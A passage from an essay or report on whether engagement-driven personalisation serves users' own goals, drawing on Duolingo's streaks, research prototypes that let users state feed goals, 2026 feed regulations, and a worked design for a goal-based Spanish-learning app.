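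Some of the messages rely on mild social pressure. A trade analysis by Deconstructor of Fun includes one from a cartoon character that reads, "It would be a bummer to lose that 36 day streak." Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo* justifies the reminders by saying that daily practice is essential for learning a language, and jokes that most people have swiped one away and "probably felt a bit guilty". The reproachful reminder discussed earlier is therefore fairly realistic, though a learner who knows the joke and can switch the messages off is in a better position than one whose weaknesses a company has secretly studied.

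The company's founder, von Ahn (2023), defends this approach in a TED talk, *How to make learning as addictive as social media*. He says Duolingo borrows techniques from social media and mobile games because it has to compete with Instagram and TikTok on the same phone. Prequel's *Let's make learning addictive social media* quotes him comparing education on a phone to "hoping people will eat their broccoli" with a delicious dessert right next to it. He also presents the approach as a way to spread education worldwide, since the app is free to use.

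The best part of this defence concerns what people would do without the app. Someone on a bus with ten minutes to spare is probably choosing between Duolingo and TikTok, since few people study a grammar book there. If a streak leads her to choose Duolingo, she gets some practice she would have missed. In the terms of Anwar and colleagues, her outside option (TikTok) is less enriching than the lesson, so some temptation benefits her. A beginner who wants to learn but keeps forgetting to practise may choose the app because of its streaks.

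The defence is weaker for someone who already studies every day. For her, a streak may affect what she does more than whether she studies, and the easiest way to keep it is to do the shortest lesson. She may eventually care more about the length of her streak than about the language, as Nguyen's account of value capture predicts.

Critics also object to features that affect the lessons themselves. *When Gamification Spoils Your Learning* (2022) examines Duolingo forum posts about the misuse of the app's game-like features. It describes user competitions and "hearts", which penalise learners for too many wrong answers. Hearts may discourage careless guessing, but they also give learners a reason to avoid hard exercises. The Taipei system let students submit any number of wrong answers without penalty, and those who made more attempts tended to do better on the exam. People who post about a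 feature are more likely than most to have strong feelings about it, so the study can identify problems but not show how common they are.

Another flashcard system tries to fix the problem by changing what it rewards. *Memdora* (2026) cites Duolingo's research as evidence that streaks and rewards bring people back, but warns that rewarding people just for turning up may lead to superficial engagement. Its users instead earn credits for studying for five minutes without a break or reviewing 100 cards in a day. This is probably an improvement, but both are proxies for learning, since someone can flip through 100 cards without trying to remember any of them.

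Duolingo could run an experiment to settle much of this dispute, which the figures on return visits and the complaints on the forums cannot settle. It would hide the streak from a random group of new learners and give everyone, including those who quit, the kind of independent Spanish test proposed earlier for goal-based feeds. If the streak's main benefit is that fewer people give up, testing only those who stayed would miss it.

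### When engagement helps people learn

More use leads to more learning only if the amount people learn per hour doesn't fall too far. In the Freadom trial, personalisation raised reading time across the app by 20%. If children learned as much per hour as before, they would have learned 20% more from the app. If easier or less varied stories reduced what they learned per hour by a sixth, they would have learned no more than before. A larger drop would have left them worse off, even before counting whatever they gave up to read.

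More engagement therefore helps students learn when the extra activity is the kind that teaches. Mindspark's pupils worked on lessons at their own level, and those who spent more time on them scored higher on independent tests. In Taipei, students put the extra effort into solving problems, and the researchers used an exam without devices to check that it was worthwhile. In Turkey, GPT Base improved students' practice scores, probably by doing work for them that would have taught them something.

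Whether a streak helps a learner can also change over time. It may help a beginner through her first month, when she knows too little Spanish to enjoy using it and could easily quit, but be no use two years later, when she would learn more from a conversation. A company that wanted to serve her goal could use streaks at first and drop them once she practised without prompting. To decide when to drop them, it could regularly test what she can understand and say, and check whether people without a streak do just as well.

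If a company kept a feature that raised use after an independent test had shown that it did not help people learn, that would be the clearest sign that engagement had replaced learning as the company's goal. A feature that taught people faster but reduced use would put the company's priorities to an even harder test, because a company that judged its product by time spent would count the feature as a failure.

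## Prototypes and rules for personalisation by stated goals

In the trials described so far, the goal usually came from a school, a team of editors, or a company that wanted return visits, rather than from the learner. A few research prototypes start by asking users for their goals. These prototypes choose social media posts rather than lessons, and their designers measured whether people liked or recognised the results, not whether the results helped them achieve anything. The prototypes still provide useful evidence on whether people can tell a recommender what they want from it.

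### Three ways of asking

*BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply the ranking software. The user describes a feed in her own words, and a language model turns the description into two lists she can edit, one of sources and one of things to include or limit. The model then scores each post from 0 to 10 for how well it fits and removes those that score 0. She also sets how much fit, recency and popularity count. Her likes and viewing time don't change the feed afterwards.

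Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* that most people leave important things out of such descriptions. In their system, a language model interviews the user about what the feed is for, then which topics belong in it, then what the posts should be like. After each answer, the user rates how much that preference matters. One participant wanted news about "my community" and, when asked which region that meant, said north-east Ohio.

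The system in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* instead has a slider for each of 19 values, such as caring, achievement and tradition, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on every value, and each slider sets that value's weight between −1 and 1. The system ranks posts by the weighted sum of their scores. If a user sets tradition to 1 and achievement to −0.5, a post that scores 4 on tradition and 6 on achievement gets 4 − 3 = 1, so it ranks below a post that scores 2 on tradition and 0 on achievement, which gets 2.

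### What users thought of the results

The interview system had the strongest test. Popowski and colleagues recruited 400 Americans online and asked each to describe a feed by hand. Half then had the interview, while the other half read a short list of the same considerations and wrote a second description. Each person then compared the top 20 posts from their two feeds, side by side and in random order.

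Of the people who had the interview, 48% preferred the feed it produced, 29% preferred their original one and 23% had no preference. In the other group, which was given a list of things to think about, 33% preferred the second feed, 28% preferred the original and 37% preferred neither. The interview therefore helped, while the list made little difference. People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds, compared with 50% in their original feeds. This is a modest gain from a single session of about 40 minutes, and some participants may have guessed which feed they had worked harder on.

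The interview also seems to have made people more demanding. Those who were interviewed rated their original feeds lower than the other group rated theirs, perhaps because they had thought harder about what they wanted. A company that compared the two groups' average ratings could wrongly conclude that the interview had made feeds worse.

Bonsai's users tried it for longer, a median of 11 days. But there were only 15, all but one were academics, and the study had no comparison group. They built 36 feeds. Annotators checked a sample of posts against the users' instructions, and judged 70% relevant and said 7% should have been excluded. Four participants worked hard on their feeds and found it worthwhile. Five made few changes and were satisfied. The other six were disappointed with their first feed, and either stopped using it or built another. Some participants enjoyed being able to like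 a post without worrying that they would be shown more like it.

In two single-session tests of the value sliders, people tried to pick out the value-ranked version of their own X feed from two unlabelled feeds. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the first test, 141 people answered a questionnaire about their values, and the system ranked each person's feed by one value they held strongly. They chose correctly 76% of the time. In the second, 250 people set the sliders themselves. They chose correctly 73% of the time if they had moved one slider, and about 62% of the time if they had moved more than one.

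These results show that the system roughly followed instructions, but not that anyone preferred the feed or benefited from it. The paper also reports that the value-based order had almost no correlation with X's own, and concludes from this that current ranking doesn't reflect the values users want to see. But a random order would have no correlation with X's either.

### Where asking goes wrong

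People's goals are often vague. One Bonsai user wanted posts that matched their sense of humour, but found that humour hard to describe. An interviewer can help by offering examples, though Popowski and colleagues found that participants often repeated these, and some pasted them in. If a language app suggested "travel" or "business" as reasons to learn Spanish, many learners would probably choose one.

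Too much detail can also cause problems. One participant asked for *Star Wars* posts in both descriptions but got fewer of them after the interview, because the extra preferences had diluted the main one. Popowski and colleagues also suspect that very specific preferences may be less stable, which they couldn't test in a single session.

Stating a goal takes effort, which people who are used to ordinary feeds don't expect. One Bonsai user said, "I'm very lazy and I want to be more in control", and suggested a hybrid in which people state what they want and the software learns the details.

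People may also state goals that make them look good, or hide ones that don't. One Bonsai user wanted fewer posts about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down. A learner might say she wants to read Cervantes when she mainly wants to follow a television series. She may be more candid if the app lists modest goals alongside impressive ones.

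Software can misread an instruction or be unable to follow it. When a Bonsai user asked for posts from local people, the system had no location data but produced a feed anyway. Instructions that users never see also affect what is recommended. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had three language models reorder YouTube's suggestions for 9,848 viewing sessions from 97 Americans. When the prompt asked only for a good match to the viewing history, two of the models moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up for people who had watched such videos before. Asking the models to broaden the selection and demote that material greatly reduced this effect, and the new order still matched people's viewing better than YouTube's did. The study used recorded histories and did not show the new recommendations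 to viewers.

Finally, people's behaviour can override their stated preferences. Bonsai users complained that X and Bluesky kept showing them things they had asked to see less of. The Chinese sleep reminders may have backfired in a similar way. A goal-based system therefore needs to judge success by the stated goal and use behaviour only to work out how to reach it.

### The Knight-Georgetown proposals

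*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) sets out how platforms could be made to aim for long-term value. Its writers were a working group of researchers and former industry staff convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, an American centre for technology policy. They reject the idea that the only alternative to today's feeds is a chronological one, which they say rewards people for posting constantly.

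Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) defines the aim as serving users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". Evidence for this has to come from wishes users have expressed, and widespread regret or loss of self-control is a sign of failure.

The group wants platforms to disclose the data and weights used in their rankings, how they measure long-term value, and how they judge the teams that build the recommender. The last disclosure may reveal the most, because engineers will mostly pursue the few measures that affect their pay, even if the company tracks thousands. Platforms would also have to offer at least one feed designed for long-term value and make it the default for children. A platform that didn't know what benefits children in the long term would have to give them a feed without personalisation.

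The group's third proposal is a long-running comparison, or "holdout". Each year, a platform would freeze its design for some randomly chosen users for at least 12 months, while everyone else received the usual updates. It would then publish how the two sets of users differed in retention, survey answers, and measures of harm and benefit. An independent auditor would check the experiment, because a company could neglect the frozen version to make its new one look better.

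These proposals would expose changes that raise clicks this month but drive people away by next year. However, *Better Feeds* lets each platform decide how to measure long-term value, and lists daily active use as one option. A platform could then relabel retention as long-term value, which is the confusion Denton and colleagues describe. The holdout also compares this year's feed with last year's, so it would show no difference if both waste a learner's time equally. Only a trial like the one proposed earlier for Spanish learners could show whether a goal-based feed works better.

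### Objections from industry and free-speech advocates

Companies can object that ranking weights are trade secrets and that team targets may reveal unreleased products. Moehring and colleagues would let platforms report only which quarter of the range each weight falls in, and would allow some exceptions for confidential targets. They also accept that long experiments are expensive, and that a good change can look like a failure at first.

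In the United States, the First Amendment may protect a platform's choice of posts as speech, and courts have blocked several state laws on children's online safety. But in late 2024 a federal court in California allowed restrictions on algorithmic feeds for minors to take effect. The court distinguished ranking that conveys a point of view from ranking that serves a function, such as maximising time spent. Under that distinction, a rule requiring feeds to serve "long-term value" might be harder to defend than a limit on maximising time, because the platform would have to judge what is valuable. The group wrote its core proposals with American law in mind but doesn't promise that courts would uphold them.

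### Laws and products in 2026

Recent laws mostly let people refuse personalisation rather than choose what it is for. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. Regulators complained that platforms made it too hard to opt out, according to Khaleej Times' *Australia proposes to let users switch off social media algorithms* (2026).

In September, Australia's government announced a plan to make platforms notify new and existing users and ask whether they want recommended posts or only posts from accounts they follow, as NPR's *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out* (2026) reports. Parliament passed the law on 25 November and it takes effect in 12 months, according to Journal de l'Économie's *Australie : une loi impose la désactivation des algorithmes personnalisés*.

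PetaPixel's *Australia Plans New Law to Let Users Switch Off Social Media Algorithms* (2026) quotes the communications minister, Anika Wells, who expects that "lots of people will want to choose the algorithm". It also quotes a White House spokesperson who compared foreign fines on American technology companies to extortion. Khaleej Times reports that free-speech advocates feared censorship, though that concern seems to apply more to the regulator's proposed power to order the removal of posts than to the choice of feed.

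California went further in September and banned personalised feeds and autoplay for under-16s (Stanciuc, 2026, *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s*). Where a ban on personalisation applies, it prevents harmful targeting, but it also rules out a feed that a 15-year-old has asked to help her learn Spanish. A feed of followed accounts would teach her well only if she already followed good teachers and they happened to post lessons in the right order.

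Some companies have promised more direct control. El Malki and colleagues report that Threads and Instagram have announced ways for people to adjust the topics they see, and that Elon Musk has said X users will be able to change their feeds by asking Grok, its chatbot. They warn that such tools could become "user agency theatre", giving people an impression of control but changing little. Auditors could check whether the tools work by giving test accounts different instructions.

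### A design for 20 minutes of Spanish a day

Suppose a woman wants to hold a 15-minute conversation with her Spanish mother-in-law in six months. At 20 minutes a day, she has about 60 hours to prepare. The app interviews her about this goal and tells her if it looks unrealistic. An examiner who doesn't work for the company then has a 15-minute conversation with her at the start, after three months and after six, and marks each one out of 100.

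The software may use her answers, the time since she last practised each word, and anything she chooses to tell it. It may use her record of finishing exercises only to estimate whether she will finish another. It may not use her total time in the app, or learn when she is most likely to give in to a reminder. It scores each exercise as follows:

Score = chance she finishes × expected gain in exam marks ÷ hours needed

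The expected gain includes what the exercise makes possible later, since she needs some verbs before she can hold a conversation. The figures below are invented.

| Exercise | Minutes | Chance she finishes | Gain if she does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice conversation | 12 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Review of fading words | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Word-matching game | 3 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
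| Comedy clip | 10 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.23 |

The app picks the top three, which take exactly 20 minutes and should gain her about 0.35 marks. If it ranked exercises only by her chance of finishing, it would pick the clip, the game and the review, and she would gain about 0.15.

As Lerman's account implies, the company will have far more data on which exercises people finish than on which ones raise their exam marks. If the company had to assume that every exercise teaches the same amount per minute, the formula would rank exercises only by the chance of finishing. To avoid this, the company would have to randomly assign different exercises to many consenting learners and compare their later exam results.

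| Part of the design | Existing evidence | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| An interview sets the goal | Interviews improved feeds in one session | They also help people set learning goals |
| Software chooses exercises by expected exam gain | Exercises matched to each student raised exam scores in Taipei | Software can predict the gain from a single exercise |
| Lessons stop after 20 minutes, and she can raise the limit only from the next day | Most adults kept similar phone limits for 12 weeks | The limit won't reduce her learning |
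| The course and payments end when she passes two conversations a month apart | None from these studies | A company could afford this |
| She confirms, changes or drops the goal each month | Most people's wish to limit phone use lasted 12 weeks | Monthly checks are frequent enough, and the app doesn't sway her answers |

The monthly question should arrive by email rather than at the end of a lesson, when she may be pleased with herself or anxious about wasting her progress. Dropping the goal should take one click, the same as keeping it. If she drops it, the software stops recommending Spanish.

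The design would fail if its learners, including those who quit, did no better in the exam than learners who took the same lessons in a fixed order. If practice scores rose while exam marks stayed flat, the software would be optimising the wrong thing. If many people still used the app daily after dropping their goals, habit would be a likely explanation. The app should also ask each learner what she would otherwise do with the 20 minutes, in case the lessons are replacing something better.

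### Who pays for it

A company would earn very different amounts from the same design depending on who paid. Suppose advertisers pay one cent for each minute of use, a subscription costs $10 a month, and a public body pays $60 when a learner passes.

| What the learner does | Advertising | Subscription | Public payment for results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practises 20 minutes a day | $6 a month | $10 a month | Nothing yet |
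| Practises an hour a day | $18 a month | $10 a month | Nothing yet |
| Stops practising but forgets to cancel | Nothing | $10 a month | Nothing |
| Passes and leaves | Nothing more | Nothing more | $60 once |

Advertising fits the design worst, because the time limit directly reduces the company's income. Moehring and colleagues say advertising also pushes platforms towards quick results, since investors want usage to grow every quarter.

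A company that charges a subscription doesn't earn more when learners spend extra minutes on the course, but it still earns more when they take longer to reach their goal or forget to cancel. It could reduce both problems by charging a fixed price for the whole course and refunding learners who practise regularly but fail.

Public funding can reward success directly. But if a public body paid for every pass, a company could recruit people who already spoke good Spanish, so it would be better to pay for improvement since the first exam. The public body would also decide which goals to fund. It might pay for the Spanish a nurse needs at work but not the Spanish a learner needs to talk to her mother-in-law. That learner would have to adopt a funded goal or pay for her own.
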